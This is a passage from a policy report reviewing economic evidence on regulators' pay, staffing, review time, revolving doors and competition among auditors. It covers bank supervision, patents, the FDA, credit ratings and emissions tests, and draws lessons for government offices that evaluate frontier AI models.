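Better rules for inspectors are of limited use if an agency can't hire good inspectors. In a study published in 2013, the economists Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi examined a Mexican government drive to recruit community development agents for poor municipalities. The programme randomly assigned 106 recruitment sites to advertise a salary of either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos a month. Applicants took tests of intelligence, personality and motivation.

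The higher salary attracted applicants who scored better on intelligence and had earned more in earlier jobs. Applicants at the higher-paid sites were also at least as inclined towards public service as the others. These results gave no support to the common worry that raising public pay draws in people who care only about money, like the "slackers" in Gailmard and Patty's model.

The programme also chose at random which suitable applicants received job offers, so the researchers could see how salary affected acceptance. More people accepted at the higher salary, and the researchers estimated that a 10 percent rise in pay increases the supply of willing recruits by about 20 percent. People were less likely to accept jobs that were far away or in places with poor conditions, but higher pay partly offset the poor conditions.

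The experiment measured who applied and who accepted, but not how well they did the work. A raise of a third was enough to compete with the other options of many applicants for community development jobs in Mexico, but a leading AI developer can offer a senior researcher far more than a third above a government salary. The result is more encouraging for the many jobs in an AI office, such as running investigations or writing legal orders, where the office isn't competing with developers for staff.

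### How far the results carry over to AI

Some tests of AI models are almost as easy to repeat as a pollution reading. If an auditor reports that a chatbot refuses 97 percent of a set of dangerous requests, a second tester can send the same requests and count the refusals.

A back-check is harder to interpret for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Suppose one evaluator finds no danger, and a second, using different instructions and software, finds some. The regulator doesn't know whether the first evaluator was dishonest, careless or unlucky, or whether the second was wrong. If it pays evaluators for agreeing with the second test, they may learn to copy the back-checker's methods instead of looking for danger. The evaluator and the back-checker could then miss the same hazard, and the regulator would still pay the bonuses.

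The findings about money depend less on the quality of the tests. In every market for outside audits that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor, and car owners similarly choose their vehicle emissions testers. A regulator could still pay AI auditors from a central fund and assign them at random. It might need to keep each auditor with the same developer for several years, as the researchers suggest for complicated work such as financial audits, because learning how a developer's systems work takes time. It could also treat a low price as a warning sign, as in Gujarat, because an auditor that charges less than its tests would cost in computing and staff time probably didn't run all of them.

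Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditor was coming and could have run their pollution controls harder that day, but the back-checks were unannounced. An AI regulator could also check without notice by testing the public version of a model through an ordinary customer account. That would reveal whether the developer had weakened a safeguard after the official test, but not what it was doing with unreleased models.

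Measuring whether any of this made AI safer would be much harder than measuring the effects in these trials. The workplaces in the federal programme would have had about 27 serious injuries each over five years without an inspection, so a 9 percent fall was large enough to detect. A catastrophe caused by AI might not happen for decades even if every evaluator were incompetent. Researchers in Gujarat also had hundreds of plants to divide into groups, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models. Researchers could randomize which tests an evaluator repeats or which models it checks, but they couldn't learn much from comparing three developers with three others.

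Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat mainly at plants that the regulator was likely to punish. The same reforms might give the British and American AI testing centres more honest reports but not change what developers release, because the centres can't punish anyone.

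## What happens when a regulator gains or loses staff, time or money

In 1983 the US government moved an office that supervised savings banks from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, Texas, and most of the staff quit. This accidentally created something close to a field experiment, which *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche 2018) uses to study what banks do when hardly anyone is supervising them.

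### The office that moved to Dallas

American savings banks took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers. Because the government insured the deposits, a bank's owners kept the profits if risky loans paid off, but taxpayers could end up with the losses if they didn't. Shortly before the move, Congress had let savings banks put much more money into commercial property and construction, which most of their managers knew little about.

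Two groups of officials watched these banks. Examiners checked the accounts against the rules but had no authority to judge what a loan was really worth. Supervisors, who worked for the regional office, visited banks, judged their loans and managers, and pressed directors to fix problems.

Texas had wanted the regional office since the 1950s, but Arkansas's members of Congress kept it in Little Rock until their influence faded. The official reason for moving it to Dallas was that Dallas had better flights. The move seems to have had nothing to do with how risky the banks were, so a later change in their behaviour more likely resulted from the lost supervision than from whatever prompted the move.

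The office moved within months and gave its staff little help relocating. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned, including its chief. Only two field supervisors stayed, and they split almost 500 savings banks in five states. Later in the decade, a supervisor normally had no more than three savings banks. The office's president had warned before the move that people with these skills were hard to find in any job market, and a federal order to cut staff then slowed recruitment. Examinations fell by 28 percent, and most of the remaining ones were visits of less than a day instead of several days.

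Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered savings banks in the district with those elsewhere, which had to follow the same rules. In the year before the move, the share of assets in risky property investments followed the same trend in both groups. Afterwards it rose by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the district, on average, and the gap passed 7 points by the end of 1985. The district's banks also grew 15 to 21 percent more than the others.

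For example, a bank with $100 million in assets would have added about $7 million in risky investments. The average savings bank's tangible net worth was then under 1 percent of its assets, or less than $1 million for a bank this size, so losing 15 percent of the added investments would have wiped out its net worth.

A supervisor who read the banks' filings but never visited would have thought the banks were getting safer. Their reported capital rose slightly compared with banks elsewhere, but only because they counted more items such as goodwill and unrecognized losses. Without those items, their capital fell by about 1 percent of assets.

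Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lost supervision led to about 24 extra bank failures, which cost the insurance fund $5.4 billion. They projected this from how well the same kinds of risk predicted failure in other districts. Failures in the district also cost more, by at least 30 percent of the failed bank's assets. Failed banks there were about three times as likely as those elsewhere to have been short of capital a year before they closed, which suggests that the supervisor was slow to notice or act.

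Oil, the main rival explanation, does not seem to account for the increase in risk. The district included Texas and Louisiana, where a property boom could have led any lender to take more risk, but savings banks in Arkansas also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, and neither state depended much on oil. Excluding Texas hardly changed the results. Commercial banks in the district, which had other supervisors, showed no similar increase in risk. The evidence on the cost of failures is weaker because it has no comparison from before the move, though commercial banks again showed no clear difference.

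In early 1986 other regional offices lent the district 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. Examinations rose to more than three times the 1985 level, and enforcement actions rose by 76 percent. Much of the misconduct had built up earlier, when few people were examining the banks, so the rise in enforcement actions is not good evidence that the banks behaved worse in 1986.

The additional risk-taking stopped when the visitors arrived. Oil prices also collapsed early that year, which may have discouraged some banks from property lending, so the recovery is weaker evidence than the original loss. The visitors couldn't undo loans the banks had already made.

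### Distance and attention

A supervisor's staff may also become less effective if they move further away from the banks they supervise. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) studied banks after their regulator closed the field office that supervised them. These banks paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks in the same place at the same time, which made them more likely to fail.

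The effects were stronger where the closure lengthened the drive between bank and regulator, according to Gopalan and colleagues' summary, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017). They think nearby supervisors pick up information that never appears in a bank's accounts. On balance, banks became riskier after the closures, although closing an office could also make banks safer if its supervisors had become too friendly with them. Regulators choose which offices to close, so these closures are less accidental than the move to Dallas. If a regulator closed offices where it expected to need less supervision, for reasons that also led banks to expand, the study's estimate of the closure's effect would include some of that expansion.

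In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) study banks that get more supervision than they would elsewhere. The Federal Reserve supervises banks through 12 districts whose borders date from 1913. In 2014 the largest bank in the St. Louis district had $26 billion in assets, compared with $2.6 trillion for the largest in New York. A medium-sized bank can therefore be one of the most important in one district but not in another. Banks at the top of their district received more than twice as many hours of supervision as their size, complexity and riskiness would predict.

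These banks had 15 to 25 percent fewer bad loans than similar banks ranked lower in other districts, and the benefits were greater in downturns. They weren't noticeably less profitable and didn't grow much more slowly. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that a bank's earnings are 9 to 10 percent less volatile when it receives 20 percent more supervision.

That last figure depends on an uncertain estimate of how much extra supervision the top banks received. The same researchers had earlier estimated only 15 to 50 percent more hours, in the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2016). A large bank in a quiet district may also face less competition and have more to lose from a gamble. Hirtle and colleagues tried to allow for this but can't rule it out.

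Bisetti (2023) found that when the Federal Reserve reduced its supervision of some banks, their ratio of market value to book value fell by 7 percent, and that changes in risk didn't explain the fall. If he is right, shareholders also benefited from the supervision, and counting only bank failures and bad loans understates its value.

### Patent examiners with less time

A patent examiner has to decide about something new in a fixed number of hours, whereas a bank supervisor can examine the same bank again the next year. Someone testing an AI model before its release is in a position closer to the patent examiner's.

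American patent examiners get less time for each application as they are promoted, because the Patent Office expects senior examiners to work faster. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so an examiner's applications shouldn't suddenly get better when she is promoted.

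The table shows the hours allowed at each pay grade in two fields. It also shows how much more often examiners in all fields granted patents at each grade than at the lowest grade shown.

| Pay grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Rise in grant rate since GS-7, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 |
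| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 |

Experience alone doesn't seem to explain the increase, because grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually fell the longer an examiner stayed at the same grade. Experience might make examiners better at recognizing good applications or lazier about rejecting bad ones, but after allowing for it, the total increase was still about 10 percentage points.

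The last two promotions also let examiners sign decisions without a colleague's review, which could make them more lenient. But grant rates also rose after the earlier promotions, which didn't change the review requirement.

Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most work. The European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards but spend more on each application, were less likely to grant patents on the inventions these examiners had approved. Some of the extra American patents were therefore probably mistakes.

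Suppose 45 of every 100 applications deserve rejection, and an examiner with plenty of time finds them all. If her grant rate rises by 10 to 19 percentage points and every extra grant is a mistake, she now finds only 58 to 78 percent of them. The true figures could be higher or lower, because nobody knows how many applications deserve rejection.

The law requires a patent examiner to grant an application unless they find a reason to reject it, so examiners who are short of time mostly err by granting patents they should have rejected. AI developers in most countries are in a similar position, since they can release a model unless somebody with the power to stop them finds a reason to. A shortage of time to evaluate models would therefore probably lead to more missed hazards than false alarms.

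### Two more hours

Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, repeated the analysis for drug patents. They focused mainly on patents on secondary features, such as how patients take a drug, which can keep cheaper copies off the market after the patent on the active ingredient expires. When an examiner was promoted, the share of her secondary patents that the European office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points. Patents on active ingredients showed no such effect, perhaps because examiners can search for a chemical structure fairly quickly. Extra time seems to matter most when the decision takes judgement.

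In 2010 the Patent Office gave every examiner two more hours per application, roughly a tenth more time for drug patents. The quality of secondary patents improved. Because every examiner got the extra hours at once, there was no comparison group, and another change that year might explain the improvement. Still, the result is consistent with the evidence from promotions, and the 2010 change is a rare case of a regulator gaining capacity.

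Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving examiners 50 percent more time for a year's worth of secondary drug patents would bring generic drugs to market a total of 16.9 years earlier across all the affected drugs. They also estimate that the savings on lawsuits alone would exceed the cost of the extra examination. The main uncertainty is whether companies would develop fewer new drugs if they expected cheaper competitors sooner.

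The legal scholar Mark Lemley made a reasonable case against more thorough patent examination in 2001. He argued that very few patents end up in court, so it may be cheaper to let judges sort out the ones that matter. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) quotes the objection that nobody could rationally expect perfection for $10,000 to $20,000. Frakes and Wasserman's estimates rebut Lemley's argument in the case of drug patents, where mistakes are unusually expensive, but not in every field. Waiting for the courts would be a poor substitute for testing AI if the harm was severe and a court could only award compensation afterwards.

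The Patent Office had left examiners' time allowances largely unchanged since 1976. Patients and companies would get most of the savings from better examination, while the office would have to find the staff. The office charges applicants an extra fee when it issues a patent, which gives it a reason to approve applications when it is short of money. Frakes and Wasserman's proposals, published by The Hamilton Project (2023), would abolish that fee, charge more for examination, and give examiners, especially senior ones, more time.

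### Drug fees in return for deadlines

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so drugs wait when the agency is short of staff. By the early 1990s, companies and patients were angry about the wait. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies for reviewing their drugs, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. The first five years of fees paid for roughly 600 more staff.

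The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The FDA later aimed to decide on 90 percent of ordinary applications within 10 months and on priority drugs within six, although no law required it to meet these targets. Other changes probably contributed to the drop in review times, but in 2005 the economists Ernst Berndt, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that approval times had fallen considerably more than they would have without the fees.

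With more staff, a review can be both shorter and more careful. Suppose 100 reviewers handle 50 drugs a year, so each drug gets two years of one person's work after waiting 18 months in a queue. Doubling the staff could clear the queue and allow four years of work on each drug. The deadline does damage only if reviewers reach it with important questions unanswered and approve the drug anyway. For the first decade, the agency also couldn't spend the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale, which made mistakes harder to find.

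### Approvals just before the deadline

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the FDA approved an unusually large number of drugs in the two months before a deadline. The odds of a drug later being withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for these drugs as for those approved at other times, and the odds of a severe warning later being added to the label were 4.4 times as high.

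Few drugs are withdrawn, so the first estimate is very imprecise, and the data were consistent with a ratio anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8. A drug's deadline depends on when its maker applies, which has little to do with its safety, but reviewers don't choose at random which drugs to approve at the last minute. They can approve easy cases early, so the drugs still under review near the deadline may be more dangerous. Drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline are a useful comparison because many were difficult cases too. According to KFF Health News, drugs approved shortly before the deadline had more safety problems than drugs that got additional time.

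FDA officials replied in the same journal that the study had misclassified some drugs, and that the difference was no longer statistically convincing after they corrected the errors. Carpenter and his co-authors reran their analysis with corrected data and reported that drugs approved just before deadlines still had more safety problems. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues published a longer study that again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among these drugs, as well as signs that deadlines cut short discussion late in a review. The corrections are a good reason to distrust the exact figures in the original study. The general pattern seems more likely than not to be real, though Carpenter worked on all the analyses that support it.

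### Weighing speed against harm

In 2008 Philipson, Berndt and two co-authors compared the benefits and harms of the user-fee law. They estimated that what patients and companies gained from having drugs sooner was equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. To set an upper limit on the harm, they assumed that the law was responsible for every drug submitted under it and later withdrawn for safety reasons, and that none of these drugs had helped anyone. That upper limit was 56,000 years of life.

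That would leave a gain of at least 84,000 years. This figure uses a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the harm from withdrawn drugs, but it leaves out injuries from drugs that stayed on sale. In studies published in 2002 and 2008, the economist Mary Olson instead counted reports of serious side effects, including those from drugs that stayed on sale, and found more of them for drugs that were reviewed faster. Doctors don't report every side effect, and fast reviews often go to drugs for very sick patients, so her comparison is reliable only if it adjusts properly for these differences.

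Berndt and Philipson's 2005 study found no clear change in the share of drugs withdrawn after the law. But withdrawals are a crude measure. Suppose the FDA approves 250 drugs before a reform and 250 after it, and normally withdraws 3 percent, or 7 or 8 drugs from each group. If the reform raised the withdrawal rate by half, about 11 of the later drugs would be withdrawn, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

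Olson's findings and Philipson's can both be true. Faster review may have harmed more people per drug and still saved lives overall, because sick people got effective drugs sooner. The same would hold for AI only if people lose a lot by waiting a few months for a better model, because the benefit of getting it sooner would have to outweigh a small increase in the risk of a catastrophe.

### Whether added capacity has the opposite effect

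There is fairly strong evidence that losing regulatory capacity does harm. Patent examiners miss more when they have less time, and savings banks in Texas and Arkansas took more risk within months of losing their supervisors. In the inspection game, firms respond to the combination of the inspection rate and the detection rate. Moving the supervisors' office to Dallas reduced both, since examinations fell by about a quarter and the staff best able to recognize bad loans had left.

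Adding capacity seems to have the opposite effect from losing it, but less reliably. The extra hours for patent examination and the visitors to Dallas both helped, while the extra random inspections in Gujarat did little to reduce pollution. The visitors to Dallas were experienced, and their findings led to enforcement, whereas the extra inspections in Gujarat rarely led to costly penalties. The FDA got extra reviewers and deadlines at the same time, so nobody can say how safe drugs would have been with the extra reviewers alone.

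Regulators also lose capacity much faster than they rebuild it. Little Rock's supervisors left within months, and normal supervision took about two years to return, even though other districts had trained people to lend. The Little Rock office lost 37 people, while the EU AI Office's entire evaluation unit has 36, and no other government has a reserve of AI evaluators that it could lend the unit for long.

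## Evidence on pay, promotion and moves to industry

An agency that has lost its experts can replace them only if people with the same skills will accept its salaries. The gap between public and private pay has been widest, or at least best documented, in finance.

### The pay gap in finance

*Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (Philippon and Reshef, 2012) compares pay in American finance with pay in the rest of the nonfarm private sector from 1909 to 2006. Until 1933, finance workers earned over 50 percent more than others on average. This gap shrank after the government imposed strict regulation in the Depression, and by 1980 it had almost disappeared. It returned as the government lifted those rules, and by 2006 finance workers earned 70 percent more. Compared with workers of similar education, they earned 50 percent more. Finance jobs had also become riskier, which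 explains at most half of the rise in that premium.

Philippon and Reshef suggest that regulators failed to keep up with finance because they couldn't compete for skilled staff. *Are bankers paid too much?*, an earlier version of the argument on VoxEU, presented this as clear, while the 2012 paper says only that it seems so. The caution is sensible, because the long series compares finance with other private firms and doesn't measure regulators' skill or mistakes. The only figures on regulators compare the highest-paid career regulators with finance executives, who earned 10 times as much in 1980 and over 60 times as much in 2005. This ratio exaggerates the problem of recruiting an ordinary examiner, because few agencies need to hire a bank's chief executive. Deregulation also removed some of the regulators' powers while it raised bankers' pay, and weak powers alone could have caused lax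 oversight.

Comparing pay for similar jobs supports part of the argument. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Income Disparity on Financial Regulation* (2014) puts federal pay about 25 percent below private pay for similar jobs overall, and more than 50 percent below it in finance. It attributes most of the staffing crisis at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets, to low pay. The Mexican recruitment experiment also found that higher pay attracts abler applicants. None of these studies measured how many more violations a regulator would catch if it closed the pay gap.

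### Promotion and performance pay

An agency that can't match private salaries can still choose what it rewards. *Incentivizing Financial Regulators* (Kalmenovitz, 2019) studied all the SEC's enforcement attorneys from 2002 to 2017 and measured each attorney's incentive by the salary she could expect after a promotion and her chance of getting one. For example, if a promotion is worth $20,000 a year, an attorney with a 30 percent chance of it expects to gain $6,000 a year, and one with a 5 percent chance expects $1,000.

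Attorneys with stronger incentives took part in more enforcement, especially against severe misconduct. They also got tougher settlements, with larger penalties and more industry bans. Kalmenovitz compared attorneys within the same office and rank, and used salary changes caused by the SEC's switch to a new pay system. Ambitious lawyers choosing busy offices are therefore unlikely to be the only explanation for the result.

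However, promotion incentives also affected which attorneys handled which cases, according to *Incentivizing Financial Regulators*, the Drexel LeBow business school's summary of the research. If an ambitious attorney takes a case that a colleague would have handled, her case count rises but the SEC's total doesn't. Strengthening everyone's incentives might therefore help the SEC less than the differences between attorneys suggest.

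Rewarding individual performance can also cause staff to leave. Between 1981 and 2006, nine American financial regulators replaced largely automatic raises with raises based on merit. Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz (2025), in *Escaping Pay-for-Performance*, followed 30,000 of their staff and found that voluntary departures rose by 43 to 57 percent. Staff worked harder, but able employees left for better private jobs. An agency could therefore get more work done but have fewer people who can handle its hardest cases.

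### Leniency to win a job

The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it regulates. In theory, the prospect of a private-sector job can make officials more lenient or more diligent, and the same official could be more lenient in one case and more diligent in another.

The most detailed evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent Office, where examiners often leave to join the law firms that file applications for inventors. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million decisions to the examiners who made them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners approved applications from their future employers 8 to 12 percentage points more often than those from other firms. Inventors later cited the resulting patents 21 to 27 percent less, which suggests that many of the extra grants went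 to weaker inventions.

An examiner might favour a firm and later join it simply because she admires its work. Several findings make this unlikely to be the whole explanation:

- Examiners were also more lenient, by 4 to 7 percentage points, towards other firms in the same postal area as their future employer, where they might have applied for jobs.
- The extra leniency towards future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and 7 in years of weak growth.
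- Examiners who later left were more lenient towards firms near their old colleges, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the Patent Office were not.

Suppose again that 45 of every 100 applications deserve rejection and a careful examiner finds them all. If all the extra grants an examiner gives her future employer are mistakes, she finds only 74 to 81 percent of that firm's bad applications. This loss is large, but it affects far fewer cases than a shortage of time, which affects every application an examiner handles. Examiners who became patent practitioners handled only 7 percent of all applications, and only some of those came from their future employers.

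Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, found similar favours at credit rating agencies, whose analysts sometimes leave for companies they have rated. They compared these analysts' ratings with those from other agencies, before and after the analysts became likely to move. Analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers, but not those of other companies they rated. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, the effect was modest, at about 10 percent of a standard deviation.

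Leniency can matter more when one official supervises a whole industry. Each American state has a commissioner who checks that insurers can pay their claims. Tenekedjieva (2021) found in *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation* that 38 percent of commissioners later worked in insurance. These commissioners were more lenient than the others, and insurers in their states overstated their capital by up to 10 percent during the 2008 financial crisis.

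### Effort to display skill

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, found little sign of leniency among 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 accounting cases. About 31 percent of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether she charged the company's chief executive.

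SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialized in defending clients against the agency had been tougher on all three measures. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined a typical firm, the cases of those who joined a firm more specialized than three-quarters of the others had 28 percent higher damages, and criminal proceedings and charges against chief executives were each about 7 percent more likely. Better lawyers may both win tougher outcomes and get better job offers, so the prospect of a job may not have caused the extra toughness. deHaan and colleagues adjusted for education and experience, but these are rough measures of ability.

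They also found some weaker enforcement among lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. More importantly, they could study only cases in which the SEC had already filed civil charges, so their data would not show whether a lawyer had quietly dropped the strongest case against a future employer's client. An investigator at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made a similar objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached court.

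*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf 2019) has better evidence on effort. Kempf followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's who rated complex securities that investment banks were selling. A separate team at Moody's later corrected the ratings, which let her measure each analyst's accuracy. Analysts whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average were 78 percent more likely to get a job at a prestigious bank that sold securities rated by Moody's.

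To separate effort from ability, she looked at how the same analysts' work changed when their chances of a bank job changed, for example because banks were hiring more. A rise of one standard deviation in those chances improved accuracy by 38 to 44 percent. But she compared analysts only with colleagues rating similar products at the same time. If everyone at Moody's was too generous before the financial crisis, an analyst could be more accurate than other analysts there and still miss most of the risk.

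Kempf also found evidence of favours to prospective employers. Analysts who rated securities optimistically in general were no more likely to get a bank job, but rating one bank's securities optimistically made that bank more likely to hire the analyst. According to ProMarket, analysts also rated their future employers' securities less accurately in their last year at Moody's.

In 2014 the economists David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of American banking regulators. More of them left for private jobs during booms, which fits Bond and Glode's model. Moves in both directions between regulators and the private sector were also more common when enforcement was intense. In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio (2025) count this as evidence that banks reward tough regulators. But intense enforcement also makes banks need people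 who understand the rules, so they may not have been rewarding the toughest individuals.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Future employer's interest in the decision | Evidence of skill that employers can see | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Wants the patent for its client | Little, since few patents reach court | The same examiner's decisions on different firms |
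| Cornaggia and colleagues | Wants a high rating for itself | Published ratings | An analyst's ratings and other agencies' ratings |
| deHaan and colleagues | Defends companies against the SEC, but not necessarily in this case | Court records and penalties | Lawyers who left and lawyers who stayed |
| Kempf | Sells some of the securities being rated | Published ratings and later corrections | Analysts' accuracy, and their optimism about particular banks |

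A low rating of its debt hurts a company, while a law firm that defends companies against the SEC can use a tough SEC lawyer's skills for its clients. Toughness also impresses employers only if they can see that it was justified. If an AI office published its methods and findings, many employers could see who does careful work, but an evaluator whose work stays secret may have to rely more on personal contacts.

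Comparing officials with their colleagues can also hide favouritism that would show up in a comparison of how they treat different firms. Suppose officials who stay at an agency catch 50 percent of violations, while those who later leave catch 60 percent at other firms but only 40 percent at their future employer. If the future employer accounts for 1 in 20 of their cases, those who leave catch 59 percent overall and look better than their colleagues, despite favouring that employer. This may be what happened at the Patent Office. Patents granted by examiners who later left received 6 to 9 percent more citations than those granted by their colleagues, except when the examiners were dealing with future or prospective employers.

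This is worrying for frontier AI because an evaluator may see every leading developer as a possible employer. In the example, she would then catch 40 percent at all of them, and her extra skill would never show in her results.

### Cooling-off rules

Cooling-off rules limit what officials can do for a time after they leave government. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* describes American law as mainly restricting former officials from trying to influence their old colleagues. Former officials can never represent a private party on a specific matter they handled in government, and for two years they can't do so on a broader range of matters. Such rules would hardly affect an AI evaluator who left to build models, since her new job might involve no contact with the government.

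The best argument for stricter rules on moves to industry is that officials seem to respond to them. Emery and Faccio report Tenekedjieva's finding that insurance oversight became stricter where state laws made it harder for commissioners to join the industry. Some federal restrictions apply only above a salary threshold, and Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found unusually many salaries just below it, apparently because some employees give up pay to remain free to take private-sector jobs.

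Stricter rules may also deter people from joining the government. The same researchers estimate that tightening the restrictions would shrink the supply of federal workers by only 0.14 percent, according to Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*. Removing them would increase supply by 0.07 percent but raise leniency by almost 3 percent.

Deterrence therefore seems a weak objection for the government as a whole, but it could be a stronger one in the case of AI specialists, who have unusually good offers elsewhere. A loss of 0.14 percent is about one worker in 700, and losing that worker would matter if they were one of the few who could test a model for hidden backdoors.

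Suppose an engineer could earn $400,000 a year at a developer but takes a government job at $200,000 for two years. She gives up $400,000 in pay. If a rule then bars her from working for any developer for a year, and she can earn $250,000 elsewhere, she loses another $150,000. If the rule covers only the developers she has tested, she loses nothing more as long as another developer will hire her at $400,000.

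Kempf makes a similar case for narrow rules. A broad ban takes away more of an analyst's reason to work hard, while a ban on joining only the firms she has recently rated still removes the reward for favouring them. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, an evaluator who tests all of them would be barred from joining any of them, even under a narrow rule. An AI office could avoid this by assigning each evaluator to one or two developers and barring her only from joining those. She would then have little reason to favour the companies she tests and could still impress the others.

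## Evidence on overseers that compete for clients

A company that can't hire away an overseer's staff may still be able to replace the overseer. Credit rating agencies, garages that test cars and even bank supervisors can lose clients to more lenient rivals. Studies have found that this competition often makes overseers' decisions worse, but not always.

### Fitch's growth and corporate bonds

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), which are paid by the companies they rate, long dominated the rating of American corporate bonds. Fitch became a serious rival in the late 1990s, and its share of bond ratings in the typical industry rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied how the two older agencies responded between 1995 and 2006 by comparing industries where competition grew quickly with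 industries where it hardly changed. Fitch's average share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate, for example, but only from 12 to 15 percent in air, water and truck transport.

Becker and Milbourn found that Moody's and S&P gave more generous ratings where Fitch gained market share. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five was rated one step better than it would otherwise have been. The figure was one in nine when they followed the same companies over time and adjusted for the companies' finances. Companies with a lot of debt, which gain most from a good rating, benefited more than others.

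Ratings also became less informative as Fitch's share rose from 13 to 31 percent. The link between a bond's rating and the interest rate investors demanded weakened by about a third. At the lower share, companies with "speculative" ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with safer, "investment-grade" ratings, but at the higher share they were only 2.2 times as likely.

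The drop from 7.7 to 2.2 probably exaggerates the harm. The published coefficients imply that the default rate of investment-grade companies rose from about 0.3 to 0.5 percent, while that of speculative companies fell from about 2.4 to 1 percent. Inflated ratings would explain the rise but not the fall, which may be due more to a healthy economy in the years when Fitch was largest. When Becker and Milbourn controlled for the year, the industry and companies' accounts, the power of ratings to predict default still fell by almost two-thirds, though they had data on only 186 defaults.

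These results are hard to explain by companies shopping around for the best rating, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all public corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays. A company can refuse to pay for a bad rating, but it can't hide it. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits an agency would lose by damaging its reputation. Agencies first rate many bonds ten or twenty years before repayment is due, so they can profit from leniency long before anyone discovers their mistakes.

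Fitch might also have grown fastest in industries where ratings were about to rise anyway. Becker and Milbourn found no link between its share and an industry's borrowing or profits. When they predicted Fitch's later share in each industry from its 1995 share alone, they found an even larger effect, though they advise against relying on its size. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) used stronger controls for hidden differences between industries and found no sign that Fitch's growth had inflated ratings. The effect is therefore plausible but disputed.

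The effect of competition may also depend on the rival. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of governments' credit ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and S&P became more generous after Fitch gained market share but stricter after DBRS, another agency, did. Investors now have similar worries about the small agencies that rate the private loans insurers hold, and Gilmore (2025), in *Insurers and private credit*, reports criticism that these agencies may understate the risk.

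### Vehicle emissions tests in New York

Drivers need a vehicle inspection regularly and can go to a different garage each time, whereas a bond issuer may wait years to borrow again. Pierce and Snyder's survey in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* found that 27 US states leave these inspections to competing private firms, while 11 run the test sites themselves. An inspector who wants to please a customer can test a borderline car repeatedly until it passes, or test a cleaner car in its place. Some inspectors issue certificates without testing the car. In 2011, New York authorities arrested four inspectors and accused them of issuing more than 7,000 certificates for untested vehicles (Automotive Fleet, 2011).

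In 2013, Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel published a study of 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more local rivals passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The state limited what garages could charge, so they couldn't compete freely on price, and leniency was one of the few ways a new garage could win customers from established ones.

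Drivers in California also seem to reward leniency. In a 2002 study of the state's tests, the economist Thomas Hubbard found that drivers were about 30 percent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

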